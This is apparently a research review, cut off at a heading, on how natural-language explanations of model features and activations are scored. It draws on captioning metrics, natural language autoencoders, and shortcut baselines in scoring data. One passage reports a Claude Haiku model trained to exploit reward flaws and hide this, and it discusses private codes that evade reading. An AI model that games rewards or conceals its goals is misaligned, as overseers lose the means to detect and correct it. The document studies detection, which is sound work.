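If the feature were active only on the first kind of text, the test would support the whole explanation. The number of texts needed is proportional to the number of conditions, so the test should be practical for most explanations. It is harder to make sure that each text changes only one condition. For instance, "She hates Paris" in an ordinary sentence differs from the title in capitalisation as well as context, and a feature could depend on either.

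In captioning, the list of objects in an image shows whether a mentioned object is present and which objects the caption left out. For features, measured activations can replace the list in checking whether a mentioned trigger activates the feature. A researcher can test any trigger that someone can write about, whereas CHAIR's list covers only 80 kinds of object.

Nothing directly replaces the list for the second purpose, because features have no ground-truth explanations, as Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *DECODE*. The closest substitute is the explanation's recall, measured on texts from the whole range of activation strengths. But recall gives every text equal weight, while coverage gives every kind of thing equal weight, however rare it is. Suppose 95 of 100 activating texts contain "buffer" and five mention Buffy. An explanation that leaves out Buffy loses only five percentage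 points of recall, while a caption that mentions one of two objects loses half its coverage. Grouping similar texts and weighting each group equally would bring recall closer to coverage, but the result would depend on how the researcher forms the groups.

Even ordinary recall, the share of real activating texts that fit the explanation, would supply what SAEExplainer's reward lacks. The reward could be the harmonic mean of recall and the share of newly written texts that activate the feature. Oikarinen and colleagues proposed a similar combination for cheaper human studies. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, a reward of this form kept a captioning model from leaving out most of the objects, but nobody seems to have tried one on an explainer.

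## Identifying the original from its description

Measuring coverage usually requires a list of what a description should mention, but captioning researchers also have a test that needs no list. A reader sees only a caption and several images, and must pick the image the caption describes. The caption "There is an animal" fails whenever two of the images show animals. Similar tests exist for feature explanations, and one kind of explainer is trained on a close variant of this test.

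### Choosing between similar images

*Discriminability objective for training descriptive captions* (Luo, Price and colleagues, 2018) compares captions for two photographs, one of a jetliner taking off from a runway and one of a jet above the clouds. A leading captioning model of the time, trained to optimize CIDEr, described both as "a large airplane is flying in the sky". The human captions mentioned the runway and the clouds, although nobody had asked the annotators to tell the images apart.

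In the human test, five workers saw a caption with two images and chose the image that the caption matched better. The wrong image, or distractor, closely resembled the right one. Each of 5,000 images was paired with the image that looked most like it, and the test used the 1,000 pairs whose machine-written captions overlapped most. With random distractors, the caption "a large airplane" would nearly always be enough to identify the right image.

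Accuracy also depends on the number of distractors. Luo and colleagues used a retrieval model, which scores how well a caption and an image match. Given a human caption, it ranked the right image first 47.9% of the time among 1,000 images, but 26.1% among 5,000.

A caption can pass this test and still be partly false. Suppose a reader treats the caption's claims $c_1, \dots, c_m$ as independent evidence and starts with no preference between image $I$ and distractor $I'$. The odds in favour of $I$ are then

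$$\prod_{k=1}^{m} \frac{p(c_k \mid I)}{p(c_k \mid I')}$$

where $p(c_k \mid I)$ is the probability that a caption for $I$ would make that claim. If $I$ shows a dog on a beach and $I'$ a dog on grass, "a dog with a red ball on a beach" leads to the right image even if neither photograph contains a ball. The ball is about equally unlikely in both captions, so its factor is close to 1. The false claim does harm only if the distractor happens to show a ball.

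### Retrieval as a reward

Luo and colleagues also used the retrieval model to train captioning models. If $s(I,c)$ is the match between image $I$ and caption $c$, the discriminability loss is

$$L(c,I) = \max_{c'}\big[\alpha + s(I,c') - s(I,c)\big]_+ + \max_{I'}\big[\alpha + s(I',c) - s(I,c)\big]_+$$

where $c'$ and $I'$ are the other captions and images in a batch of 128, and $[x]_+$ is $x$ or zero, whichever is larger. The margin $\alpha$ is 0.2. If the right image scores 0.6 and the best wrong one 0.5, the second term is 0.1. If the best wrong image scores 0.3, the term is zero. Only the closest distractor counts, which makes it a hard negative, though only as hard as the batch allows.

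This loss alone does not produce readable captions because it does not penalise bad grammar. Luo and colleagues therefore used the reward $\text{CIDEr}(c) - \lambda L(c,I)$. The table gives results on the 1,000 difficult pairs.

| Captions | Retrieval model picks the right image | At least 4 of 5 people pick it | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 74.3% | 82.4% | – |
| Model trained on CIDEr only | 68.2% | 56.0% | 1.26 |
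| With discriminability, $\lambda = 1$ | 72.6% | 61.7% | 1.28 |
| With discriminability, $\lambda = 10$ | 79.8% | 64.6% | 1.14 |

People guessing at random would reach four out of five on 19% of pairs. A small weight on discriminability improved every column. The larger weight helped people a little more but lowered CIDEr and made some captions hard to read. For a plane at sunset, the model with $\lambda = 1$ produced "a plane flying in the sky with a sunset". With $\lambda = 10$ it produced "a sunset of a sunset with a sunset in the sun", which repeats the distinctive word and leaves out the plane.

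The first and last rows show that the retrieval model did better with captions from the $\lambda = 10$ model than with human captions, but people did far better with the human ones. Luo and colleagues checked for overfitting with a second retrieval model that was not used in training, and it gave almost the same figures (79.1% and 74.1%). But the second model had the same architecture, so the check cannot rule out that the captions had adapted to retrieval models of this kind.

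Later work kept the idea and changed the retrieval model. *Show, Tell and Discriminate* (2018) uses "self-retrieval", which rewards a caption for matching its own image better than it matches a batch of distractor images. *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward* (2022) rewards the similarity that CLIP assigns to the caption and its image, with an optional reward for grammar, and uses retrieval to test how distinctive the captions are. Fluency remained a problem. *Fluent and Accurate Image Captioning with a Self-Trained Reward Model* (2024) reports that typical failures of models trained on CLIP-based rewards include captions that end too early, and uses such failures as negative examples to train a better reward model.

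There is much less evidence on hallucination. Luo and colleagues did not count false objects, and measurements of hallucination under a retrieval reward are hard to find. Their SPICE scores offer a partial check. With $\lambda = 10$, the colour score rose from 7.2 to 12.9 and the number score from 8.9 to 15.7, while the object score barely changed and the relation score fell from 6.2 to 5.4. This suggests that many of the added colours and counts were right, but SPICE does not separate false details from correct ones that the references leave out. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) found that rewards based on one overall rating of a caption reduced hallucination but led to many more missing facts, though those were not retrieval rewards.

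*Re³Cap* (2026) uses retrieval to find errors in captions. It retrieves descriptions once with the image and once with the caption, and treats differences between the results as signs of hallucinations or omissions. As with the red ball, this can catch a wrong or missing detail only if the detail changes what the search returns.

### Generating images from an explanation

An explanation of a feature has no single original to find, but it should lead back to inputs that activate the feature. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024) built a test of this kind for vision models in *CoSy*, short for Concept Synthesis. A text-to-image model turns the explanation into images, usually 50. The researchers then compare the neuron's activations on those images, $b_1, \dots, b_m$, with its activations on a control set of ordinary photographs, $a_1, \dots, a_n$, using two scores:

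$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{nm}\sum_{i,j} \mathbf{1}[a_i < b_j], \qquad \text{MAD} = \frac{\bar{b} - \bar{a}}{\text{standard deviation of the } a_i}$$

AUC is the chance that a generated image activates the neuron more than a control image does. MAD (mean activation difference) also reflects how much more the generated images activate it.

Kopf and colleagues first tried the method on output neurons of four image classifiers, whose correct names are known. The correct names had an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, and random names between 0.44 and 0.49. They then compared explanations of 50 hidden neurons in each of six models. MILAN's explanations averaged between 0.44 and 0.65, close to chance. CLIP-Dissect scored between 0.78 and 0.95. INVERT, which picks labels from the dataset's own categories, scored between 0.73 and 0.96, but it had an advantage because it chooses its labels by AUC. Explanations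 of neurons in earlier layers generally scored lower.

MILAN often produced descriptions such as "white areas", "similar patterns" or even "nothing". Kopf and colleagues note that a text-to-image model can hardly turn these into images. Some of the low scores may therefore be due to the image generator rather than the explanations, although a description that nobody can picture is of little use.

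CoSy penalises vague explanations but favours narrow ones. Suppose a neuron's activation is about 2 on dogs, 1 on cats and 0 on everything else, and that dogs and cats each make up 0.5% of the control photographs. The right explanation is "pets", for which the generator draws as many dogs as cats. For "animals", a tenth of its images are dogs and a tenth are cats.

| Explanation | AUC | Mean activation on generated images |
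|---|---|---|
| "dogs" | 0.998 | 2 |
| "pets" | 0.995 | 1.5 |
| "animals" | 0.595 | 0.3 |

"Dogs" beats the right explanation on both scores. CoSy generates every image from the explanation, so it doesn't test whether the explanation also covers the cats. The control set has so few cats that they hardly matter, and they count only when they outrank a generated image. This agrees with the label tests by Oikarinen and colleagues, where the scores CoSy uses, inverse AUC and MAD, nearly always caught labels that were too broad but missed many that were too narrow. Image generators also tend to draw typical examples, so "animals" might produce more dogs than a fair sample would contain, which could reduce the penalty for an overly broad explanation.

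As with SAEExplainer's reward, adding recall on real activating inputs would counter the bias towards narrow explanations.

### Turning an activation into text and back

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) come closer to the captioning test. Anthropic researchers introduced them in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). An NLA describes $h$, the whole list of activations at one token in one layer, rather than explaining a feature across many inputs.

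The *verbaliser* is a copy of the model under study that receives $h$ in place of a word and writes a few short paragraphs, $z$. The *reconstructor* is another copy, cut off after the layer that $h$ came from, which reads $z$ and predicts $h$. The verbaliser's reward is

$$r(h,z) = -\lVert h - \hat{h}(z)\rVert_2^2$$

where $\hat{h}(z)$ is the reconstruction. If both lists have length 1, as in the released version, the reward equals $2\cos\theta - 2$, where $\theta$ is the angle between them. A perfect reconstruction scores 0. The researchers report progress as the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 for always guessing the average activation and 1 for perfect reconstruction.

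Training happens in two stages:

1. Claude Opus 4.5 reads text snippets and writes summaries of what a language model would probably be "thinking about" where each snippet ends. The verbaliser learns to write these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learns to predict activations from the summaries. This explains 30 to 40% of the variance.
2. The verbaliser writes several explanations of each activation, and reinforcement learning favours those with the best reconstructions. The reconstructor keeps learning from the new explanations. This raises the figure to between 60 and 80%.

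The reward doesn't require the text to be readable or true. The summaries give the verbaliser a readable style to start from, and a penalty for drifting from that style helps preserve it. In early runs without the first stage, some explanations became garbled, much like the repeated sunsets, even as reconstruction improved.

The reward also differs from Luo and colleagues' because it uses no distractors. It measures how close the reconstruction is to one activation, but does not test whether the explanation would fit a similar activation equally well.

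### Useful explanations full of false claims

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. It scored usefulness, truth and writing separately. The same language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, judged all three but was shown different information for each.

- For utility, the judge sees only the explanation and answers questions. Twelve classification tasks ask about properties of the original text, such as its topic or tense. Suffix selection asks which of ten passages comes next. A third task asks whether the model went on to answer, refuse or request clarification.
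- For source support, the judge sees the explanation and the text that the model had read. It splits the explanation into claims and labels each one supported, contradicted or unsupported. *Assertion risk* is the share of claims with either of the last two labels, or one minus claim accuracy.
- For writing quality, the judge sees only the explanation and counts unclear wording, contradictions and needless repetition.

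| Released NLA for | Classification accuracy | Suffix selection accuracy | Assertion risk | Share of tokens in such claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 98.0% | 92.6% | 74.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7% | 96.6% | 83.1% | 67.5% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7% | 98.2% | 76.3% | 55.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 99.0% | 76.4% | 56.9% |

More than three quarters of the claims were unsupported or contradicted in all four NLAs, yet the judge nearly always found the right continuation. Both can be true for the same reason that a caption with an imaginary ball can lead to the right photograph. If the nine wrong passages come from other documents, a correct theme is enough to rule most of them out. For example, one source text gave the singer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation correctly described the text as being about someone's real name but gave three invented names.

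These figures measure whether the source text supports a claim, not whether the claim is true of the model's computation. The judge skipped claims about hidden processing and predictions of later text. An unsupported claim among those it did assess could still reveal something about the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues investigated an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The NLA explanations mentioned Russian well before the answer began, and the researchers later found faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. The prompt would not have supported a claim that the user was Russian, but the claim would have been informative about the model. A supported claim may also describe something in the text that the activation does not contain.

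To find out whether explanations carry more than a theme, Lek and colleagues used hard negatives. They took pairs of similar texts and wrote a question with opposite answers for each pair. "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book" have the same words, but differ on who lent the book. The score is

$$\log \frac{p(y \mid z_{\text{matched}})}{p(y \mid z_{\text{hard}})}$$

where $p(y \mid z)$ is the probability that the judge gives to the right answer after reading explanation $z$. The matched explanation belongs to the text in question, and the hard negative to its near-twin. An explanation that mentions only a book and a loan scores zero.

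Lek and colleagues trained their own NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B with the original method. The score rose from roughly 0.6–1.1 at the end of the first stage to 1.2–2.4 within a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning, so the explanations came to carry specific information. Most of the increase came from the near-twin's explanation misleading the judge more, not from the matched explanation helping more. Some imbalance is expected, because a judge with no explanation is at chance. Raising the probability of the right answer from 0.5 to 1 adds only $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, while there is no limit to how much a wrong explanation can subtract. Late in training the matched explanations added 0.31 to 0.49, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.68 to 0.82 for the right answer.

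Confabulation increased over the same period. Lek and colleagues combined assertion risk and writing defects into an index, which correlated with the variance explained at 0.78 for Qwen, 0.96 for Gemma and 0.90 for Apertus. Two quantities that both rise during training tend to correlate, so these figures do not establish that better reconstruction causes false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly flat rate of false claims in their Claude NLAs, using a different judge and different models.

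The two findings conflict less than they seem to. In the new runs, assertion risk rose by at most 11 points during reinforcement learning and ended at about 78 to 84%, so it must have started at around two thirds or higher. Most of the confabulation apparently comes from the first stage, where the verbaliser learns to imitate summaries full of quotations and names, whether or not the activation contains those details.

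### A reward that depends on more than the average

Lek and colleagues also identified a gap in the reward itself. If several activations fit an explanation, the best single guess depends only on their average. Let $\mu(z)$ be the average of all unit-length activations that explanation $z$ could describe. The lowest expected error is then

$$2 - 2\lVert \mu(z)\rVert_2$$

If four equally likely activations point right, left, up and down, their average is zero, so the expected error is 2. The explanation "horizontal" rules out two of the four, but right and left also average to zero, so the expected error is still 2 and the explanation gets no credit for being informative.

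Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the explanation, and asks it to predict the noise. Suppose the true activation points right and the noisy copy lies between right and up. "Horizontal" now helps, because it rules out up. The reward adds up the errors over a range of noise levels:

$$R(h,z) = -\frac{1}{2}\int_{-8}^{8} \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon - \hat{\epsilon}(x_\lambda, \lambda, z)\rVert_2^2 \, d\lambda$$

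Here $\epsilon$ is the added noise, $\hat{\epsilon}$ the prediction, $x_\lambda$ the noisy copy and $\lambda$ the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio. In the four-way example, "horizontal" raises the expected reward by about $\log 2$ because it halves the possibilities.

| Model and reward | Classification | Suffix selection | Behaviour (F1) | Assertion risk | Writing defects per explanation |
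|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, original reward | 79.7 | 97.6 | 74.9 | 83.7% | 1.63 |
| Qwen, Flow-NLA | 80.3 | 96.6 | 72.9 | 71.9% | 0.99 |
| Gemma, original reward | 84.2 | 96.2 | 82.4 | 77.8% | 1.38 |
| Gemma, Flow-NLA | 83.8 | 96.2 | 84.8 | 60.8% | 0.89 |
| Apertus, original reward | 77.5 | 96.0 | 73.6 | 81.3% | 1.50 |
| Apertus, Flow-NLA | 78.4 | 95.4 | 69.6 | 72.8% | 0.75 |

Flow-NLA lowered assertion risk by 8 to 17 points with little change in utility, apart from a four-point drop in predicting Apertus's behaviour. It mostly kept confabulation from growing during reinforcement learning and did not remove what was already there, so 61 to 73% of claims were still unsupported or contradicted. Lek and colleagues caution that the new reward still favours predicting activations over staying true to the text, and that other differences between the compared systems limit how much they can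 attribute to the reward.

### Identifying without describing

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that reconstruction is the wrong kind of test for an explanation, because a text that lets an activation be recovered must pick it out from others but need not be right about what it does. They imagine an explanation that lists apologetic words on which the activation occurs, such as "unfortunately", and adds that the model has decided to break bad news gently. The reconstructor may need only the list, in which case the claim about the decision could be true, false or missing without affecting the score.

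Their other example is a model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, which seems to form an internal representation of Texas before answering "Austin". "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both identify Texas, but only the first indicates the representation's role in reaching the answer. If a reconstructor recovers only the idea of Texas, both phrases get the same score.

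A high score does not guarantee a true description, and how often false descriptions score well has to be measured. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, changed individual claims in explanations from the released Qwen NLA and measured the effect on reconstruction. The change made a clear difference for only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims. This is a lower bound, since a similar check detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Paraphrasing left the score largely intact, whereas masking the content words destroyed it, so the reconstructor evidently depends on the gist.

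Dingeto's explanation is that the activation mostly lacks the specifics. Simple classifiers trained on the activations were about a third as good at recovering specific facts as at recovering the general topic. A verbaliser that has learned to write detailed summaries will then fill in details that the activation doesn't contain, and the reward barely penalises this.

Denamganaï (2026) tested the distinction more directly in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, also with a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. The reconstructor turned competing explanations into activations, which were compared with the real activation. The original explanation's reconstruction was closest in all 320 comparisons with explanations of other conversations. It was closest in 60.2% of comparisons (95% interval 47% to 73%) with copies of the original that had one claim changed, such as "trademark" to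 "copyright".

Changing one claim in an explanation barely affected the accuracy of the reconstruction. The reconstruction from an original explanation was about 22 degrees from the real activation. Changing one claim increased that angle by 0.06 degrees on average, while a light paraphrase that kept every claim increased it by 1.78 and an explanation from another conversation increased it by 23.86. Under the reward formula, these three changes lower the reward by roughly 0.0008, 0.02 and 0.46, respectively.

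The 60.2% is poor evidence that the score is insensitive to truth, however, because Denamganaï assumes that the original explanation is true and says openly that this is an assumption. Lek and colleagues found that 92.6% of claims from the released Qwen NLA were unsupported or contradicted. If a similar share applies here, most of the comparisons were between two false claims. Even if true claims always scored higher than false ones, the original would then score higher in only about 54% of comparisons, since the result would be random when both claims were false. The share of false claims may be lower for these conversations, and the edits may have targeted claims that were more often true. A fair test would start from claims that someone has checked against the conversation. The tiny angles and Dingeto's result do not depend on the original explanation being true, and they are better evidence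 that single claims have little influence on the score.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had already tested which claims matter by deleting them one at a time from explanations of Claude Opus 4.6's activations. Deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the text hurt more than deleting unrelated ones. They note that one might therefore expect further training to reduce confabulation, but it did not. The reward would discourage false claims only if they made reconstruction worse, and the test shows just that they help less than true ones.

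Šekrst and Geld read the same result as evidence that the reconstructor responds to how close a claim's wording is to the activation, not to whether the claim is true. The result would fit equally well if the reconstructor were responding to partial truth. One explanation mentioned the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", a historical source that the text did not name, but the text was about Korean historical records, so the claim conveyed the right subject despite being false in its details. Deletion cannot distinguish between these two readings.

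Their conclusion also goes further than their argument. They call the reconstruction score completely insensitive to claims about what an activation does, but concede elsewhere that such claims can change the reconstruction. An experiment by the NLA researchers showed this. A system prompt rewarded Claude Opus 4.6 for even numbers while the user asked for an odd one, and the model usually gave an even number. The researchers edited the NLA explanation to say that even numbers were penalised, then reconstructed an activation from each version. Adding the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's own activation made odd answers much more common, and had a larger effect than adding a random change. A false account of this activation would therefore have changed the reconstruction, though nobody has measured how much this would have lowered the reconstruction score.

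### What the NLA researchers advise

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat an explanation as a hypothesis to check by other means, and do not present reconstruction as proof that it is true. For example, they searched the training data for the cause of the Russian answers. They recommend reading explanations for themes and distrusting individual details, because claims about themes were true more often than specific claims. Claims that recurred in the explanations of neighbouring tokens were also more reliable.

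Paraphrasing, translating or reordering the explanations made reconstruction only slightly worse, so there was little sign of a private code between verbaliser and reconstructor. Denamganaï reached a similar conclusion with the Qwen NLA. But private codes are possible in principle. Dingeto trained small NLAs on synthetic texts, and in all five runs with the standard method, the reconstructor came to rely on false wording that meant little to an independently trained reconstructor.

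Šekrst and Geld accept the advice but object that independent checks are missing where they matter most, such as when a model conceals a goal. The NLA researchers did test one such case, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 from an earlier study, whose training had taught it to exploit flaws in its reward system and to hide this. Automated investigators equipped with an NLA could identify the cause without access to the training data, which the researchers had not reliably seen with earlier tools. This is good evidence that NLAs can suggest the right hypothesis. It does not give an accuracy rate for claims about a model's reasoning, and no published study of NLAs seems to have one. (Whether a verbaliser needs the activation to produce such claims is a separate question.)

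Šekrst and Geld propose reusing the editing method to test claims about what an activation does. A researcher changes the claim and reconstructs the activation from each version. If the reconstruction stays the same, the score is not evidence for the claim. If it changes, the researcher adds the difference to the model's activation and checks whether the behaviour changes as the claim predicts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used this method to change a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse", and it worked about half the time. Šekrst and Geld point out that even a success leaves some doubt, because the model may be responding to the edited content as it would to a new instruction.

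## Scores that can be earned without reading the description

An NLA explanation can score well on reconstruction even when most of its claims are false, but the reconstructor still has to read it. On some other tests, a system can do well without reading the description, or without access to the thing described. Researchers find these shortcuts by running *blind baselines*, systems from which they withhold something the task seems to require.

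### Captions copied from similar photographs

Devlin, Gupta and colleagues (2015), in *Exploring Nearest Neighbor Approaches for Image Captioning*, tested how well a system could do without composing any captions. Their method finds the training photographs that look most like the test photograph, typically 50 to 200 of them, and pools their captions into a set $C$. It then returns the caption

$$c^* = \arg\max_{c \in C}\ \max_{M \subset C} \sum_{c' \in M} \text{Sim}(c, c')$$

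where $M$ is a group of $m$ captions and Sim is BLEU or CIDEr. In words, it picks the caption that best matches some large group of the others, so a few odd captions do no harm. The method uses the test photograph only to look up its neighbours, and never checks the copied caption against it.

*Language Models for Image Captioning* (2015) reports that copying a caption from the most similar photograph scores 11.2 BLEU. A consensus caption is safer because it would fit many similar photographs. On the COCO test set, it scored 27.9 BLEU and 0.886 CIDEr, and only one of seven captioning models scored higher on either metric. Human captions scored lower, at 21.7 BLEU and 0.854 CIDEr.

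The copied captions did worse with human judges than on the metrics. The judges rated 27.6% of them as at least equal to a human caption, compared with 34.0% for a model that wrote its own captions and had almost the same BLEU score. By 2018, captioning models were scoring above 1.0 on CIDEr, so copied captions would no longer rank near the top.

Copying worked best on photographs that closely resembled the training set, and did worse than the captioning model on unusual ones. Devlin and colleagues therefore proposed reporting scores by similarity to the training images, or collecting test images differently, but they did not build a new test set. The same baseline would be easy to run on a system such as SAEVerbalizer, by giving each test feature the explanation of the training feature whose direction is closest.

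### Choosing a caption without seeing the image

In another kind of test, a model must pick a photograph's true caption over hard negatives, which are false captions meant to be difficult to rule out. Earlier tests made the false captions by rule, such as by swapping or shuffling words, and many came out absurd, like "The grass is eating the horse".

*SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested two models that read only the captions. One rates plausibility and the other rates grammar, and each picks the caption it rates higher. On nine of ten existing tasks, at least one of these models beat all 17 versions of CLIP in the study.

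| Task | Best CLIP model | Plausibility model | Grammar model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CREPE, swapped words | 32.7% | 70.8% | 50.9% |
| ARO, attributes | 63.4% | 82.6% | 58.4% |
| ARO, word order in COCO captions | 44.9% | 59.8% | 74.3% |
| VL-CheckList, objects | 87.9% | 82.5% | 58.0% |
| SugarCrepe, replaced objects | 96.9% | 49.4% | 50.0% |
| SugarCrepe, swapped objects | 67.5% | 49.2% | 50.0% |

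The last two rows come from the replacement that Hsieh and colleagues built in three steps:

1. ChatGPT writes false captions, with instructions to keep them sensible and grammatical.
2. People remove any that happen to be true of the photograph.
3. For each pair of captions, the researchers compute how much higher the true one scores on plausibility and on grammar. They divide the plane of these two gaps into small cells, and keep equal numbers of pairs from each cell and the cell opposite it through the origin.

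After the third step, every pair in which the true caption looks more plausible has a counterpart in which the false caption looks more plausible by about the same margin. The two text-only models therefore score about 50% by construction.

Repairing the benchmark changed conclusions about training methods. Training CLIP on false captions with swapped words raised its accuracy on old-style swaps from 68.8% to 94.5%, but on SugarCrepe's swaps only from 70.8% to 76.2%. Most of the apparent gain came from learning to spot badly made captions.

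The third step guards against only the two models used in it. Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues (2025), in *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar*, found that the grammar model scored 52.7% on SugarCrepe, but two related models scored 67.8% and 68.5%. A captioning model that received no images scored 82.4%, while the CLIP model they tested scored 72.9%. Part of the problem is length. When ChatGPT had made a caption false by adding an object or attribute, the false caption was longer and therefore less probable as a whole, so a language model could pick the true one over 90% of the time.

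Udandarao and colleagues recommend drawing true and false captions from the same source, and asking models to match several captions to several images at once. The matching task works because a model that can't see the images picks the same caption for every image, so with two images and two captions it must get one image wrong.

The first recommendation matters for features too. If researchers take activating texts from the web and have a language model write near misses such as "Goodbye Tom", a scorer may be able to tell the two groups apart by style. It would be safer to have the model write all the texts, then sort them by the feature's measured activation.

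The number of captions attached to each image can also reveal which image is right. *Whispers from the Neighbors* (Vo, Shoer and Penamakuri, 2026) studied a search method that compares a caption with an image and with the other captions attached to it. To avoid comparing a caption with itself, a tester might remove it from the right image's list, which leaves four captions there and five on every wrong image. Under this setup, one refinement of the method seemed to add 5.3 to 8.1 percentage points of accuracy on COCO. When every image lost one caption in the same position, the gain was at most 0.7 points.

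### Marks that give the answer away

Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found such shortcuts in data used to score feature explanations. The main example is a set of fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia for 500 random SAE features from GPT-2 small. In each run, a language model judged the marked tokens in short texts, usually 20 that activated the feature and five that did not.

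The software cuts each activating text to 17 tokens around the point where the feature is most active, so the peak is on the ninth token, the centre, in 91.3% of these texts. It then marks every token with at least 30% of the text's highest activation, which nearly always includes the centre.

Non-activating texts have no activations to determine which tokens to mark, so the software marks a set number of tokens at random positions. It resets the random number generator to the same seed for each text, so the marks fall in the same places every time, almost never on the centre. Non-activating texts also have more marks, 3.6 on average compared with 1.9 in activating texts, because the software bases the number on all active tokens and not just the strong ones.

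Chen scored two rules that use neither the explanation nor the words of the text. The position rule is to answer yes if the centre token is marked. The count rule is to answer no if the text has the number of marks used for non-activating texts. The table gives balanced accuracy, where chance is 0.5.

| Test data | Position rule | Count rule | Language-model scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, 500 features | 0.979 | 0.969 | 0.838 |
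| Gemma 2 2B, 12 features | 0.552 | 0.981 | 0.794 |
| Built with the current delphi software | 0.978 | 0.944 | – |

The Gemma runs use longer texts with the peak anywhere, so the position rule is barely better than chance there, but the number of marks still reveals the answer. Delphi is the software that Paulo and colleagues released for detection and fuzzing. By default, it no longer puts the peak at a fixed position. But it always marks the token three quarters of the way through a non-activating text, so the position rule for delphi is to answer yes when that token is unmarked. Chen also found that 10 of the 50 test texts for each feature had already been given to the explainer, because delphi draws both sets with the same seed. The windows in SAEBench are centred too, but its detection test shows them without marks, so neither rule can be applied.

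There is an exact limit on what such rules can score. Suppose a rule answers yes to a share $q_+$ of the activating texts and a share $q_-$ of the others. Its balanced accuracy is $\frac{1}{2}(1 + q_+ - q_-)$. The best possible rule answers yes to every pattern of marks that is more common among activating texts. This gives the bound

$$\text{balanced accuracy} \le \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 + \text{TV}(P_+, P_-)\big), \qquad \text{TV}(P_+,P_-) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_S \lvert P_+(S) - P_-(S)\rvert$$

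where $P_+(S)$ and $P_-(S)$ are the frequencies of pattern $S$ in the two groups. In the delphi data, the telltale token is marked in all non-activating texts and 4.3% of activating ones. The distance TV for that one token is 0.957, so the best rule that looks only at it scores about 0.98.

If activating and non-activating texts had the same distribution of marks, the total variation distance (TV) would be zero, and any rule that used only the marks would perform at chance. Chen therefore suggests giving each non-activating text the marks of a randomly chosen activating text. Nobody seems to have built such a test yet.

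### Order in the simulation data

OpenAI's 2023 simulation data contains a different clue, the order of the excerpts. The files list each neuron's five top-activating excerpts before the random ones. For 400 GPT-2 XL neurons, Chen predicted 1 for every token in the first five excerpts and 0 for all other tokens. These predictions had an average correlation of 0.227 with the real activations, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's published predictions, and correlated better than GPT-4's on 287 of the neurons.

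GPT-4 did not see the order of the excerpts, so it cannot have used this rule. What the comparison shows is how far a scorer can get by knowing only which excerpts are active. The correlation splits into two parts:

$$r = \sqrt{(1-v)(1-\hat v)}\; r_{\text{within}} + \sqrt{v\,\hat v}\; r_{\text{between}}$$

Here $r_{\text{within}}$ is the correlation within excerpts, after subtracting each excerpt's mean, and $r_{\text{between}}$ is the correlation between the excerpt means. The share of variance that lies between excerpts is $v$ for the real activations and $\hat v$ for the predictions. A prediction that is constant within each excerpt has $\hat v = 1$, so the first term is zero and the score is at most $\sqrt{v}$. On these neurons $\sqrt{v}$ averages 0.288, and predicting each excerpt's mean activation for every token in it would easily beat GPT-4.

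Chen also scored the neurons with Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers instead of writing text. Jev averaged 0.197, a lead of 0.037 over GPT-4, but 0.027 of that lead came from the part of the score between excerpts. Those points are legitimate, since a good explanation should help a scorer recognise which excerpts activate the neuron. But the part within excerpts is the better measure for comparing how well two scorers find the right tokens.

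### Did the scorers use the shortcuts?

Chen's results show that the stored fuzzing runs contain the answers, but not that the language models used them. For a subset of 50 features, Chen checked the few texts where the position rule gives the wrong answer, 16 for each of three scorers. The scorers accepted 9 or 10 of the 11 activating texts with an unmarked centre, and rejected all five non-activating texts with a marked one. They apparently judged these texts on their content, though 16 is a small number. It is harder to rule out that the scorers used the count rule. They tended to do better on features where that rule did better, but this could also be because sharply defined features are easier to score by either method.

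The marks are also partly a reconstruction. Neuronpedia did not store them, so Chen regenerated them from the software's code and had to infer which version was used. An error in the reconstruction would affect only the positions of the marks in non-activating texts. If those positions were completely random, the position rule would still be expected to score 0.880, but it would no longer clearly beat the language models. An error would not affect the count rule, which does not depend on positions.

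A flawed test could still rank features correctly. To check, Chen compared Jev's simulation scores for 49 features on the stored texts with those on texts without the position clue. The rank correlation between them was 0.732. The stored-text scores had a lower rank correlation, 0.512, with the scores of a rule that predicts activity only at the centre. By a criterion fixed in advance, this does not show that the clue reorders features. But the check could miss a partial effect, because on artificial scores the criterion detected reordering only when the centre rule had a weight of about 0.6 or more.

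Training a scorer on such data carries a more obvious risk, because the scorer can learn to predict activations without using the explanation. Chen trained a small model on explanations and stored texts for 360 features to predict which tokens activate a feature. It scored 0.526 on new features, while the same model trained without explanations scored 0.438. On texts without the position clue, the model trained with explanations fell to 0.193.

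### Shuffled explanations on repaired texts

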